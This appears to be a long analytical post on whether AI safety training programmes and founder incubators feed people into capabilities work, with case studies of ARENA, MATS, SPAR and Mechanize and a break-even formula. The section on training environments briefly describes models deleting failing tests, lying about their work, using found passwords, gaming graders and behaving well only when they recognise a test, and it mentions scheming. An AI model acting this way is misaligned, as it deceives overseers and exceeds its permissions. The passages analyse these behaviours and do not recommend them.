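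BlueDot Impact's website gives a higher figure: 25% of graduates "land impactful roles" within six months. It doesn't define an impactful role. A quarter of 10,000 would be 2,500 people, but BlueDot says on the same page that only a few thousand people in total are working to make AI go well. The 25% therefore probably covers only some graduates or includes many jobs outside AI safety. BlueDot also says that hiring managers at all the major AI companies recruit from its community. That will appeal to people who want to work at those companies for any reason, and BlueDot has not published how many graduates the companies hire or for which roles.

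### ARENA teaches skills that both sides need

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a five-week bootcamp in London and the clearest case of a safety programme that teaches general engineering. Participants build a small language model from scratch, train agents by reinforcement learning and apply RLHF to a language model. They also learn to interpret models and test them for dangerous abilities. In 2023, ARENA also taught training at scale. Most of this would be useful to someone joining a pretraining team.

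ARENA acknowledges that it teaches "skills applicable to both" AI safety and general AI development, and one of its two main criteria for choosing participants is how likely they are to go into safety instead of general development. It advertises mostly where people already know about AI safety, such as the 80,000 Hours job board. Its eighth round, in May and June 2026, received 571 applications. Of the 27 people who started, 26 finished.

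All 26 participants answered a survey on the last day. Six had full-time safety jobs lined up, but had received the offers before the bootcamp began. Another six were in the middle of a hiring process, two of them because of contacts made in London. Eight were applying for safety roles and five planned to. The remaining participant was heading for work that combines AI safety with biosecurity. ARENA did not publish how many were also considering ordinary AI jobs.

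A survey on the last day of a course records what participants hope to do. In a discussion of ARENA's 2023 round, a reader worried that the shortage of safety jobs would push some participants into capabilities work, and warned that what someone does in the first year is weak evidence of where they will be in two or three. An organiser replied that the five full-time participants in the first round had all gone on to worthwhile safety work. The organiser promised to reconsider if later check-ins found more than a trivial share of early participants in capabilities work, but predicted that they would not. ARENA's reports on its two 2026 rounds cover only people who had just finished, so they cannot show whether that prediction was right.

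ARENA's surveys give some idea of how much the bootcamp might help someone who later joins a laboratory. Participants in the eighth round estimated that they would have needed 9.6 weeks to learn the same material alone. For someone who would have learned it anyway, the bootcamp saves about a month and adds some contacts. The effect could be larger for people like the participant who said its main benefit was the structure and motivation for the learning "to actually happen".

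There is little sign so far that ARENA's growing popularity has brought in less committed people. On arrival, participants rate from 1 to 10 how confident they are that AI safety is the right field for them. The average was 7.7 in autumn 2024, when ARENA had about 350 applicants. It rose to 8.3 in January 2026, with about 370 applicants, and fell to 7.4 in the round with 571. These groups are small, and a low rating may not mean low commitment, since a doctoral student from another field may doubt their suitability while worrying a great deal about AI. By the end of the program, the average was 8.7 in both 2026 rounds.

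### SPAR and ERA

SPAR is a part-time, remote programme in which mentees work with a researcher for three months, usually for 5 to 20 hours a week. It does not require research experience. For spring 2026 it offered more than 130 projects and widened its scope to include biosecurity and anything that might help advanced AI go well.

In a later round that year, Kairos (2026), which runs SPAR, received 6,000 applications, up from 2,400 six months earlier. It expected to accept well over 500 people, or about one in eleven or twelve. Many of the extra applications were weak, but the number of strong ones also rose. Many applicants said that recent events, such as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, had made them interested in AI safety. This is some evidence against the view that safety programmes are growing mainly because people want lucrative AI jobs, although applicants have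 a clear incentive to tell a safety programme that they care about safety.

Kairos also used an AI agent to search for alumni of all its programmes who now had full-time safety jobs, and staff then checked each one by hand. They found about 80 at organisations that met what Kairos calls a relatively high bar. In a job advertisement, Kairos says it has trained more than 1,000 people, so the 80 are at most 8% of them. Many of the others are still students or took part only recently. Kairos calls its count conservative, and the search may well have missed people. Kairos did not publish a similar search for alumni at AI companies, though the same agent could have done one.

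ERA has supported more than 200 fellows. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* lists 27 of them and where they work, but ERA chose these 27 because they are working to reduce the risks of frontier AI. The list therefore can't show what share of all fellows went into such work, or what share went into capabilities. It also appears to be out of date for one alumna, whom it places at GovAI, while a profile of her higher up the same page says that she now works on AI governance at Microsoft.

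### Wide intake and engineering content

| Programme | Applicants admitted | What participants do | Whom the outcome figures cover | Share in capabilities work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot's 2022 course | 76% | Reading and discussion | All 342 students, two years later | None published |
| AI Safety Camp | About 80% in 2018, from memory | Short research projects | 101 people looked up, 24 survey replies | None published |
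| SPAR | 8–9% or somewhat more | Part-time research projects | Alumni of all Kairos programmes with safety jobs | None published |
| ARENA, mid-2026 | About 5% | Machine-learning engineering | All 26 who finished, on the last day | None published |
| ERA | No rate published | Research projects | 27 chosen alumni | None published |
| Clay's nine fellowships | Varies | Mostly research | 647 profiles, a third to a half of alumni | 4.5% at frontier laboratories outside safety teams |
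| MATS | 4.3% in summer 2025 | Full-time research projects | Several different groups | 1% to about 9% |

The table cannot show whether wider or more technical programmes send more people to capabilities work. The only two sets of figures come from selective fellowships, and they are not independent, because MATS fellows make up a third of Clay's sample. The open courses and the engineering bootcamp, where critics would expect the most people to go into capabilities work, have published nothing on how many do.

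The share of people who enter safety work seems to fall as a programme opens up. About 80% of Clay's fellows were in safety, against 36% of BlueDot's 2022 students and about 14% of its participants overall. But the people who don't enter safety differ between programmes. A teacher or lawyer who takes BlueDot's course and returns to work has not moved into capabilities, and no laboratory was likely to hire them to train models. A wide intake should raise the capabilities share only if it brings in people who can build AI or will soon learn to.

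So the programmes to worry about are those that combine wide intake with engineering content, and none in the table does. BlueDot's 2022 course was open but taught little engineering, while ARENA teaches a lot of it to a few carefully chosen people. TARA's *Widening AI Safety's talent pipeline* describes a programme closer to this combination, a 14-week technical course for engineers and students who cannot leave their jobs or degrees. Participants can apply what they learn at their current employer, which a list of career changes would not show.

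ARENA turns away about 95% of its applicants, partly to avoid training people for general AI development, but it puts its exercises on a website where anyone can study them. Its selection process therefore limits who gets a place in London, but not who can learn the skills. Nobody has published how many people use the exercises or where they work. ARENA intends to add user accounts and progress trackers to the site, which would give it a way to ask users where they work.

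Even if every programme published a capabilities share, the shares would be hard to compare because programmes select different kinds of people. A third of Clay's fellows attended programmes in policy or journalism, and few of them could get a job training models. If all of the 30 or so people at frontier laboratories came from the other programmes, the share for those programmes would be nearly 7%, compared with 4.5% for all fellows.

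Definitions also differ between sources. ARENA listed the participant going into AI safety and biosecurity as not planning to pursue a safety role, yet SPAR now runs biosecurity projects. ERA might count the alumna who works on AI governance at Microsoft as a success, while Clay might count her in the 4.5% if he treated Microsoft as a frontier laboratory.

The programmes also share alumni. More than a fifth of Clay's fellows had attended at least one other safety fellowship, and 13 had gone directly between MATS and SPAR. Gabriel Mukobi, who launched Stanford's student club, is also on ERA's alumni list. So far the club and the fellowship have only had to decide whether to claim a shared alumnus as a success. If someone like him went to a pretraining team, each would have to decide whether to count him.

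Comparing shares can also hide differences in the number of people involved. If 1% of BlueDot's 10,000 alumni worked on capabilities, that would be 100 people, more than three times as many as Clay found working at the laboratories outside safety teams. Most of them might have done the same work without BlueDot, because any group of 10,000 people interested in AI will include some who build it.

One researcher could request Clay's dataset and apply the same definition to all nine fellowships, which would partly solve these problems. But the dataset has too few cases for a firm answer. If half of the 30 people at frontier laboratories had attended MATS, its rate would be about 7%, twice the rate for everyone else, but in a sample this small that difference would still fall just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. All nine fellowships are also fairly selective, so comparing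 them would reveal little about open courses.

BlueDot's 2022 course would be a better place to look, because BlueDot knows what all 342 students planned before they began. Someone could look up the 219 who did not go into safety, find any who now build more powerful models, and check their applications to see whether they had already planned to.

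## Programmes for founders, and the start-ups that sell to AI laboratories

Most of the programmes compared so far prepare people for jobs that already exist. Founders create jobs, so a single founder can bring dozens of people into safety or capabilities work. In November 2025 Ryan Kidd of MATS argued that AI safety has too few founders and respects them too little. Oliver Habryka replied that encouraging more founders would probably lead to companies that help the laboratories train stronger models. One such company, Mechanize, already existed, and within a year Google had hired its chief executive and more than ten of its engineers.

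### Kidd's case for founders

*AI safety undervalues founders*, which Kidd wrote with ChatGPT and calls "a lot of hot takes", argues that the field needs people who can set up research organisations and training programmes more than it needs individual researchers. Kidd reports that applications to be a MATS mentor were growing by 50% a year and applications to be a fellow were growing faster, but the number of working researchers was growing by only 25%. He would like the field to be 10 to 100 times larger in eight years, which would require growth of 33% to 78% a year. At 25%, it would be about six times larger.

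Kidd thinks such people are scarce partly because those who worry most about AI catastrophes tend to be sceptical, cautious and drawn to theory, while a founder has to win over investors and release products before they are finished. Researchers also often get more prestige, higher pay and easier access to the offices where grantmakers spend their time, so ambitious newcomers try to become researchers. Kidd also blames grantmakers for holding back young organisations. He writes that after an influential 2022 memo warned that growing too fast would dilute the field, the frontier companies, "apparently unconcerned by dilution", doubled or tripled in size every year.

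He also thought that AI safety, or at least AI security, was about to become mainstream, and that worse alternatives would flourish if the safety community did not claim the money and attention. He mostly proposed ways to raise founders' status and make it easier to start an organisation. He wanted podcasts to interview founders, career advisers to present founding an organisation as a standard path, funders to describe the organisations they want to exist, and shared offices such as Mox to hold events for people thinking of starting one.

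Kidd, himself a founder, acknowledges a conflict of interest in arguing that founders deserve more respect. His own career gives the argument some support, though. He says that without a workshop Lightcone ran in the winter of 2021–22, he would probably have struggled to make the contacts that helped MATS grow.

Kidd's point about temperament also counts against his proposal. If people who worry about AI are seldom good at starting companies, a programme that selects for entrepreneurial talent will tend to admit people who worry less, as MATS may have done by selecting for technical skill. Unlike a MATS fellow, a founder has no mentor to keep the work on safety. Kidd hopes that higher status will attract people who are both worried and enterprising, but it will also attract people who mainly want the status.

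An experienced researcher who replied to Kidd wanted more good founders but did not want to promote the career loudly to junior people, because founders constantly have to judge what would help without a mentor to defer to, and often get no clear sign when they are wrong. The researcher struggled to think of a successful safety organisation without at least one highly experienced co-founder. Another reader wondered whether Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had started with such a co-founder. A different critic thought new organisations were most valuable when they took on neglected problems, and worried that incubators and pitches would produce "the 5th evals company", meaning one more company that tests models.

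### Incubators and investors

The incubators Kidd recommends start with people at different stages. Entrepreneur First, an investor originally from London, is known for backing people who do not yet have a company or a co-founder. Its def/acc programme does the same for "defensive acceleration", which means speeding up technologies that protect people. Fifty Years, a San Francisco venture capital firm, runs 5050 to help scientists and engineers become founders. Catalyze Impact helps people set up new AI safety organisations, while Seldon Lab works with young companies trying to make advanced AI safer or more secure. Halcyon Futures looks for capable leaders and helps them launch projects.

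These programmes can ask applicants what they want to build and why, but they have less influence over a company once it has customers. An incubator that works with founders for a few months has about as much influence afterwards as a fellowship has over alumni who work elsewhere. It has more if it keeps a stake in the company, but then it also has a financial reason to want sales to grow.

Some investors think safety and profit can go together. Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, now runs the Safe AI Fund, which backs companies that sell safety products. He argues in *How profits can drive AI safety* that philanthropy and regulation can't make AI safe at sufficient scale by themselves. He compares safety start-ups to the cybersecurity industry, which he values at $300 billion and credits with making online business possible. The fund's investments include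 Lucid Computing, which provides cryptographic assurance of where an AI model is running, and the AI Underwriting Company, which is developing insurance standards for AI agents.

Companies have good reason to buy these products, which protect them from losses. They have much less reason to pay for a lower risk of human extinction, because nearly all the benefit would go to other people. Ralston partly agrees, writing that profit alone is unlikely to deal with the gravest dangers, such as misaligned systems that threaten humanity's survival. Investors may therefore steer a safety start-up towards smaller risks that customers will pay to avoid. The evidence that profit caused mission drift in microfinance was mixed, but the poor people whom lenders meant to help were also their paying customers, unlike most of the people who would benefit from a lower risk of extinction.

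One of Kidd's critics thought it very difficult to find an idea for a safety start-up that venture capitalists would fund. Founders who looked for one might waste years on something that appealed to investors but did nothing for safety. The main use of a start-up's product can also change even if the product stays the same. Goodfire, which Kidd credits Halcyon with helping to launch, studies the internal workings of AI models. A customer could use this research to find out whether a model is deceptive, or to find out why it performs badly and make it more capable. It would therefore help to know what customers do with a safety company's product, as well as how much of it they buy. Ralston gives no sales figures or examples of use for the fund's companies, so the investments show that some investors will back safety products, but not that a company can grow large by selling them.

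### Habryka's reply

Habryka and Kidd had different people in mind when they talked about founders. Habryka's central examples in AI safety were the founders of Anthropic, OpenAI and arguably DeepMind, followed by those of Mechanize. Kidd thought first of the founders of organisations such as Redwood Research, METR, Apollo, GovAI, BlueDot and MATS itself. Much of their disagreement about whether founders have done good therefore depends on whether one counts the founders of the three laboratories.

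Habryka also wanted more people to start organisations, but only people with a good understanding of the problem. An ordinary start-up learns from its sales whether its product is good. Habryka argued that market forces do not favour AI safety, so founders need their own view of what would reduce the danger and their own ways of checking it. He thought they should develop that view by writing publicly, or by working for a long time with someone who does. Another participant said that nonprofits get most of their feedback from funders, AI companies and peers in the San Francisco Bay Area, and that the AI companies strongly influence those peers' opinions.

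Without such judgement, Habryka expected young founders to pursue whatever made money. The default outcome, he wrote, was "a bunch of vaguely safety-adjacent RL environments that get sold to big labs". In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned it a high score. He guessed that such products make things worse. He wasn't confident of that, but he was fairly confident that they don't make things much better.

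The two also disagreed about whether the field can correct its mistakes later. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd wrote that he didn't really understand the worry about dilution, because grantmakers and advanced programmes can keep their standards high however many people apply. Habryka answered that rejected applicants often stay around, and that they may feel entitled to the field's money, learn to imitate what selectors look for and press for lower standards. Kidd replied that he had not felt much such pressure at MATS, though he conceded that it might come with time.

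Founders are a harder case for Kidd than the applicants he has turned away from MATS. A weak research nonprofit will often have to close if a grantmaker refuses to fund it. But a start-up can go to ordinary investors, who may like it for the same reason the grantmaker turned it down. Raising the standard for grants would therefore do little to stop a company that sells to AI laboratories.

### What a training environment is

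A training environment is a simulated workplace in which an AI model practises tasks. Mechanize, which builds these environments, compares each task to the take-home test that an employer might give a programmer. The model gets written instructions and enough time and computer space to produce a complex solution, and a grader then gives the solution a numerical score.

Suppose the task is to repair a fault in an online shop's payment software. The model makes 100 attempts, and the grader runs hidden tests on each one. If 10 attempts pass, the laboratory adjusts the model to make the steps in those 10 more likely and the steps in the other 90 less likely. The laboratory repeats this with thousands of tasks, until the model can repair faults it has never seen. It can also run the same tasks without adjusting the model, to measure how capable the model is. A test of an AI model's abilities is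 therefore quite close to a training environment, and people who are good at designing one can often design the other.

Many people understandably count this as capabilities work. Laboratories buy environments so that their models can do more, and the better an environment resembles a real job, the more useful the resulting model will be. Mechanize's *How to fully automate software engineering* predicts that a shortage of realistic environments will soon hold back this kind of training. It says the company's immediate goal is to end that shortage and accelerate progress "toward a fully automated economy".

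But a grader can reward good behaviour as well as finished work. In the payment example, it could deduct points if the model deletes a failing test, lies about what it did or uses a password it happened to find. One participant in the discussion thought selling environments of this kind did more good than harm. Models that lie less and take fewer unauthorised actions would be safer to use for safety research, and slower progress would give people more chances to catch early signs of scheming. But the same participant thought people who understood the dangers of advanced AI very well should usually do other technical safety work instead.

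The argument is plausible for an environment that mainly teaches honesty or restraint, but it depends on the quality of the grader, because if the grader misses a subtle form of cheating, training will reinforce the cheating. The defender added that environments should not make models much better at recognising tests, since a model that recognises them could behave well only while it is being checked. As with RLHF, good behaviour also has commercial value, because customers will give more work to an agent that doesn't delete their files.

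The grader's scoring criteria are a better guide to an environment's effect than the seller's description. If nearly all the points are for finishing the task, the environment mostly makes the model more capable, even if its designer came from a safety group and deducts a few points for cheating.

### From Epoch to Mechanize

Epoch, a research group later known as Epoch AI, was founded in 2022 to study trends in machine learning and improve forecasts of when AI might transform society. Its seven founding members included Jaime Sevilla, who became its director, and Tamay Besiroglu. Many people concerned about AI relied on its work.

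On 17 April 2025 Besiroglu and two colleagues at Epoch, Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil, announced that they had started Mechanize. In *Announcing Mechanize, Inc* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), they promised simulated workplaces, tests and training data to enable "the full automation of the economy". They expected most of AI's value to come from doing ordinary jobs, and pointed out that the world's workers earn about $60 trillion a year. Their investors included Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe; Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster; and Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic.

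The reaction to Mechanize was swift and often hostile. In Arab Times' *AI expert starts new company to replace all human workers with AI*, Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, said he respected the founders' work at Epoch but was "sad to see this". Dyos (2025), in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*, called Epoch an AI governance institution, which makes Besiroglu's move look like a change of sides. On a forum for effective altruists, one critic feared that Mechanize would become another Anthropic.

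Others replied that Epoch had never been a safety organisation. It measured AI progress without taking a position on the danger, and its founders had said on podcasts that they did not find the usual arguments for an AI catastrophe convincing. According to The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents*, Barnett argued that if automation makes society richer overall, the gain outweighs the harm from lost jobs. Someone who believes that and thinks catastrophe is unlikely has no reason to see Mechanize as a betrayal.

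Some of the anger was about money. Open Philanthropy had funded Epoch, and in February 2023 Epoch was raising money to cover its work until September 2025. One commenter suggested that if an organisation's views change before it spends a grant, it may owe the donor the unspent part. Another asked whether 80,000 Hours would then have to refund its donors, since it had recently turned mainly to AI. Critics also suspected that Mechanize would use tests that Epoch had built, but gave no evidence that it had.

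Epoch wished the three founders luck on social media, which some people took as approval. According to Arab Times, one of Epoch's directors called the affair a "comms crisis". Sevilla wrote on the forum that people at Epoch held different views, and that he had helped start it to gather evidence about AI and its risks. He had become more sceptical of the risks as he learned more. He now favoured faster development on the whole, partly because it might improve the health of his older relatives, and worried more about concentrated power than about a violent AI takeover. But despite opportunities at major AI laboratories, he had stayed at Epoch because he thought his work there did more good. He pointed out that some of the best-known warnings about AI draw heavily on Epoch's research.

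Mechanize is better evidence for selection than for a change of aims at Epoch. Epoch needed people who were good at measuring and forecasting AI, and such people may be fascinated by its progress without being afraid of it. The three founders seem to have started Mechanize because of what they believed, not because they had trained for safety work and failed to find a job in it. No account of its founding involves an incubator, so Mechanize is a poor example of what programmes for founders produce. But Epoch brought the three together and gave them a reputation in the subject, which probably made the company easier to start.

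One critic concluded that organisations should hire people who share their values. That would suit a group that explicitly aims to reduce AI risk, but it could harm a research group like Epoch, whose forecasts are useful to people on all sides partly because its staff disagree. Epoch would be less credible if it hired only people who already believed that AI was very dangerous. Another commenter thought the responsibility lay with funders, who should consider what the whole organisation believes and does as well as the project they are paying for. Funders could do that without telling researchers what to conclude.

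### The deal with Google

Mechanize describes itself as a software company that sells environments to the leading AI laboratories for training their models. It began with software engineering. Earlier in 2026 it raised $9.1 million at a valuation of $500 million. That investment bought less than 2% of the company, so those investors are unlikely to have dictated its direction. Mechanize was already building what its founders wanted to build and what the laboratories wanted to buy.

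In August, SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) reported, citing Business Insider, that Google was in talks to pay around $1.5 billion to license Mechanize's technology and hire some of its staff. The licence would be non-exclusive, so Mechanize could still do business with other laboratories. Google's coding agents had a weaker reputation than those of Anthropic and OpenAI. The Next Web's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* compares the talks to a 2025 deal in which Google hired the founders of Windsurf, a coding start-up, and licensed its product for a reported $2.4 billion. Unlike Windsurf, which sold a tool for programmers, Mechanize would help Google train its models.

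The proposed price comes to more than $40 million for each of Mechanize's 35 people. Few safety organisations could compete with that, no matter how much status the field gave their founders.

The deal was complete by 12 September, according to Sina's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), which also draws on Business Insider. Besiroglu had been at Google DeepMind since August, and more than ten Mechanize engineers had reportedly moved there too. They were mainly working on mid-training, a stage between pretraining and final tuning. Guive Assadi became chief executive of Mechanize, which expected to continue its other business. The $1.5 billion figure comes from the earlier talks, and Google may have paid a different amount.

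This is capabilities work by almost any definition, and at least one person doing it came from an organisation that safety donors had funded. A list of Epoch's alumni would now show Besiroglu at DeepMind, but not the Mechanize recruits who moved with him, unless they had also worked at Epoch. Counting alumni can therefore miss much of a founder's effect, whether the founder starts a company like Mechanize or a safety organisation that hires dozens of researchers. But skilled programmers in San Francisco had plenty of other ways into an AI laboratory, so Mechanize may have changed their employer more than their kind of work.

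### Two companies against about 150

Kidd's best reply to Habryka was that he knew of only two start-ups from the safety community that sold training data or environments, Mechanize and Calaveras, compared with about 150 organisations that promoted AI safety. He added that there were surely other start-ups that made AI less safe.

If Kidd's figures are roughly right, selling environments was uncommon among safety founders in late 2025. But he did not publish a list of the 150, and his count gives every organisation equal weight. Adding Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, as Habryka would, raises the number from two to only five, yet any one of those laboratories has probably had more effect on AI than most of the 150 put together. Most of Kidd's examples are nonprofits, which depend on donors and so have less reason to sell to laboratories. A count of for-profit start-ups alone would better show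 what happens when safety founders need customers.

Kidd was particularly excited about the projects Halcyon had helped launch, including Goodfire, the AI Underwriting Company and Lucid Computing. Habryka was much more pessimistic about them and offered to bet on how they would look in five years, judged by a small panel they both trusted. He also thought it was too early to count companies that sell environments, because the business had only recently become very profitable, and he offered to bet that many more would appear within one or two years.

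The business has grown. The Information reports that Fleet, a two-year-old company that sells environments, went from $1 million in annualised revenue late one year to more than $60 million the next. In July 2026 Bespoke Labs raised $40 million to build environments that train and test agents, and its investors included people from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*). Three months later, Plato raised $16 million to build simulated jobs for agents, with money from Microsoft's head of AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*).

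None of these three has an evident origin in a safety group, so they support Habryka's view of the market without showing that safety founders are moving into it, though the longer of his two deadlines runs until November 2027. They also suggest that laboratories would have had environments to buy if Mechanize had never existed, which reduces the harm attributable to its founders' time at Epoch. But Google was willing to discuss paying $1.5 billion for one small company's technology and some of its staff, so it evidently did not think the other sellers were just as good.

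## How many capabilities hires would cancel one safety hire

Whether a programme does more good than harm depends on how much it changes its alumni's careers, and on how the harm of one more capabilities hire compares with the benefit of one more safety hire. A short formula combines these two factors.

### The break-even point

Let s be the share of participants who go into safety work after a programme, and s0 the share who would have done so without it. Let c and c0 be the same two shares for capabilities work. Finally, let w be the harm of one extra capabilities hire, measured in safety hires. If w is 2, one capabilities hire cancels two safety hires. If w is 0.1, it takes ten capabilities hires to cancel one safety hire. The programme's net effect per participant, in safety hires, is:

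(s − s0) − w(c − c0)

If the programme raises both shares, it breaks even when w equals (s − s0)/(c − c0). It does good if w is lower than that and harm if w is higher. These three examples are invented:

| Invented programme | Safety share, with and without it | Capabilities share, with and without it | Break-even w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective fellowship | 80%, 40% | 10%, 5% | 8 |
| Same fellowship, different applicants | 80%, 40% | 10%, 15% | None |
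| Broad AI community | 20%, 15% | 30%, 20% | 0.5 |

For every 100 participants, the selective fellowship adds 40 people to safety work and 5 to capabilities work. It does harm only if one capabilities hire cancels more than eight safety hires.

In the second row, the alumni end up with the same mix of jobs, but more applicants were heading for capabilities work when they applied. The fellowship therefore takes five people out of capabilities work instead of adding five. It has no break-even point because it both increases safety work and reduces capabilities work, and the more harmful capabilities work is, the greater the fellowship's benefit.

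The broad community adds 5 people to safety work and 10 to capabilities work for every 100 participants, so it does good only if w is below 0.5. The threshold is lower when the alternative is staying narrow. If a selective fellowship of 100 people becomes a broad community of 2,000, the net effect changes from 40 − 5w to 100 − 200w, which is an improvement only if w is below about 0.31. If w is 0.4, the broad community is better than nothing but worse than the fellowship it replaced.

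For real programmes, s and c are hard to measure, and s0 and c0 are mostly guesswork. MATS's most recent counts imply that about 75% of alumni work in safety and 9% in capabilities. If 40% would have gone into safety anyway and 8% into capabilities, the break-even w is 35. It falls to about 0.8 if those shares would have been 70% and 3%, and nothing MATS has published rules out either case.

The formula also counts only whether people enter a field, not when. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* includes testimonials that illustrate the difference. Neel Nanda, who now does safety research at Google DeepMind, expected to go into finance and nearly accepted a job at the trading firm Jane Street. If field-building changed his path, the field gained a whole career. Julian Hazell, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, would probably have entered the field eventually, but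 a grant and a fellowship made him useful much sooner. The formula would count their effect on Hazell as zero, although a few extra years of work have some value.

### Two guesses by the same person

In 2023 Ryan Kidd, answering critics on behalf of MATS, estimated that one additional typical fellow working on safety was worth 5 to 10 additional typical capabilities researchers. That puts w between 0.1 and 0.2. Kidd argued that most capabilities researchers "do pointless stuff like image generation" and that safety research had more easy discoveries left. By 2026, in the discussion of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Kidd thought that 10 wasn't a crazy figure but that one new safety researcher probably offset closer to 100 new capabilities researchers (w = 0.01 at 100).

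All three hypothetical programmes have a net benefit at any of these values of w. Even at 0.2, the broad community has a net gain of 3 safety hires per 100 participants, and broadening the fellowship is better than keeping it narrow. Anyone who accepts Kidd's numbers should therefore worry much less about broadening than its critics do. But if w is 0.01, a programme could add 99 people to capabilities work for each person it added to safety and still have a net benefit. Nearly every programme would meet that standard, so it is little help in choosing between them.

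Kidd runs one of the programmes in question and published no calculation for either figure. The bigger problem is that both estimates concern the typical capabilities researcher, and alumni of a selective AI safety fellowship may not be typical, since some have joined Anthropic's pretraining team. Suppose that 90 of every 100 alumni in capabilities work build ordinary products, with a w of 0.01, and the other 10 help train frontier models, with a w of 5. The average w is then about 0.51, just enough to make the broad community harmful. Almost all of that average comes from the ten who help train frontier models, and Kidd's argument about image generation does not apply to them.

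The value of w also depends on how easily each employer could have hired someone nearly as good. If it is equally easy for both, w stays the same. But a rich laboratory may hire everyone who meets its standard, while a safety organisation has money and supervisors for only a few. In that case each capabilities hire adds to the laboratory's staff, but many safety hires fill places that someone nearly as good would have filled, so w is higher than a comparison of the two jobs would suggest.

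### The argument from ratios

In the same discussion, a reader defended field-building with made-up numbers. Suppose there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme adds 500 people to each group. The totals become 10,500 and 1,500, and the ratio improves from 10:1 to 7:1. The reader thought it very pessimistic to assume that half of the participants would go into capabilities.

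The safety figure is close to the field's actual size in 2025, after it had nearly tripled in three years, according to *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*. The 10,000 figure is only an illustration.

The ratio improves whenever a programme adds more than one safety researcher for every ten it adds to capabilities, so using the ratio as the test is the same as setting w to 0.1. This would make w depend only on how many people already work on each side, and capabilities hires would become more harmful as the safety field catches up. With 100 capabilities researchers for every safety researcher, the same reasoning would give Kidd's newer figure of 0.01, although Kidd did not give this as the reason for the change.

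The ratio is the right thing to look at in one simple model. Suppose dangerous AI will arrive after 100,000 researcher-years of capabilities work. With the original numbers, it arrives in 10 years, and by then safety researchers have done 10,000 researcher-years of work. With the 500 recruits on each side, it arrives about six months sooner, but safety researchers have done nearly 14,300 researcher-years. If the danger depends only on how much safety work people finish in time, the programme has helped a great deal.

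Now suppose the programme sends 900 people into capabilities and 100 into safety. The ratio still improves, from 10 to 9.9. The total amount of safety work rises by less than 1%, while dangerous AI arrives ten months sooner. This is a bad trade if some preparation takes a fixed amount of time however many people work on it, as negotiating a treaty or setting up a new regulator might. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) raises a similar concern about using AI to do AI research, which could speed up AI without speeding up the human and institutional processes that have to keep pace with it.

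Faster progress can also make safety research less productive. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that safety researchers learn from the AI systems available at the time and use them in their work. If development goes twice as fast, each generation of systems is current for half as long, so researchers make less progress before the next one replaces it. In the example with 500 recruits on each side, each generation would be current for about 5% less time, and 50% more safety researchers should easily make up for that. The objection is much stronger in the second example, where progress speeds up by 9% and the number of safety researchers grows by only 10%.

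The reader's calculation also compares the field before and after the programme, so it ignores what the recruits would have done anyway. If all 500 safety recruits would have joined the field regardless, but the 500 capabilities recruits would not, the ratio without the programme would have been about 6.7 to 1. The programme would then have made the ratio slightly worse, even though it appeared to improve it from 10 to 7.

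Counting people will also become less informative as AI does more of the research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests that automation may speed up capabilities more than safety, because progress in safety is harder to measure. If so, safety's share of research could fall even as its share of researchers grows. One participant in the online discussion guessed that perhaps half of the people starting on AI safety in the next year would never catch up with AI systems as researchers. Another replied that safety people do very little of their good through research, and most of it by helping others understand the situation. On that view, a safety hire who explains AI risk to policymakers may be worth far more than one who writes papers, so the number of capabilities hires that would cancel one safety hire depends on what the safety hire does.

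### Founders, leakage and worried insiders

The formula counts someone who founds a frontier laboratory as a single capabilities hire. Suppose the selective fellowship has trained 1,000 people, adding 400 to safety work and 50 to capabilities work. If w is 0.2, the net gain is equivalent to 390 safety hires. If the fellowship also led one participant to found a laboratory that did as much harm as 2,000 ordinary capabilities hires, that would cancel another 400 safety hires, leaving a net loss of 10. The 2,000 is invented, but the possibility is hard to dismiss because the safety community played a part in founding the three best-known laboratories.

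*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues showing that splitting an industry among more companies shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. A founder who staffs a new laboratory entirely with rivals' former employees could therefore make AI development more dangerous without changing the number of capabilities researchers.

Safety founders are just as easy to undercount. By 2023 MATS alumni had started three teams or organisations that hired other safety researchers. One was Apollo Research, whose founder, Marius Hobbhahn, says it "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS". Founders on either side are so rare that a survey of a few hundred alumni may miss the most important ones, and its average would then be badly wrong.

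Safety research can also speed up capabilities, as happened with RLHF. If k is the amount by which a typical safety hire speeds up AI, measured in ordinary capabilities hires, then each safety hire is worth 1 − kw instead of 1. When w is 0.2, a safety hire loses a fifth of its value if k is 1 and all of it if k is 5. One participant in the discussion suggested counting some alignment researchers as capabilities researchers, because methods that control today's models may make AI more useful without ever working on systems much smarter than people. This participant no longer believed the most extreme version of the argument but knew people who did.

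Research that makes a product safe enough to sell could also do harm. A company can't sell a household robot that sometimes injures children. If researchers fix that fault but miss a rarer and much worse one, they may have helped bring the robot to market. This is most worrying if AI fails suddenly rather than gradually, since small failures would then give little warning of large ones.

Funders could try to limit the leakage. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a fund that would pay only for safety projects whose measured correlation with capabilities stays below a threshold. In its model, the threshold can be higher if dangerous AI is far off, and must be lower if much safety work remains. Fellowships could apply a similar test to their research projects, but this would not measure what fellows work on afterwards.

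Some people think certain capabilities hires do good. 80,000 Hours has defended listing jobs at frontier labs, including some outside safety teams, because it thinks they can be the best step for some of its readers. The reader who made the argument from ratios also thought it was probably good on balance for capabilities researchers to know about AI safety. They might be more willing to change sides if the evidence changed, though they might also use ideas from safety research to build stronger models. If such a person makes a lab much more careful, their w could be negative, and they would count as a gain in the formula.

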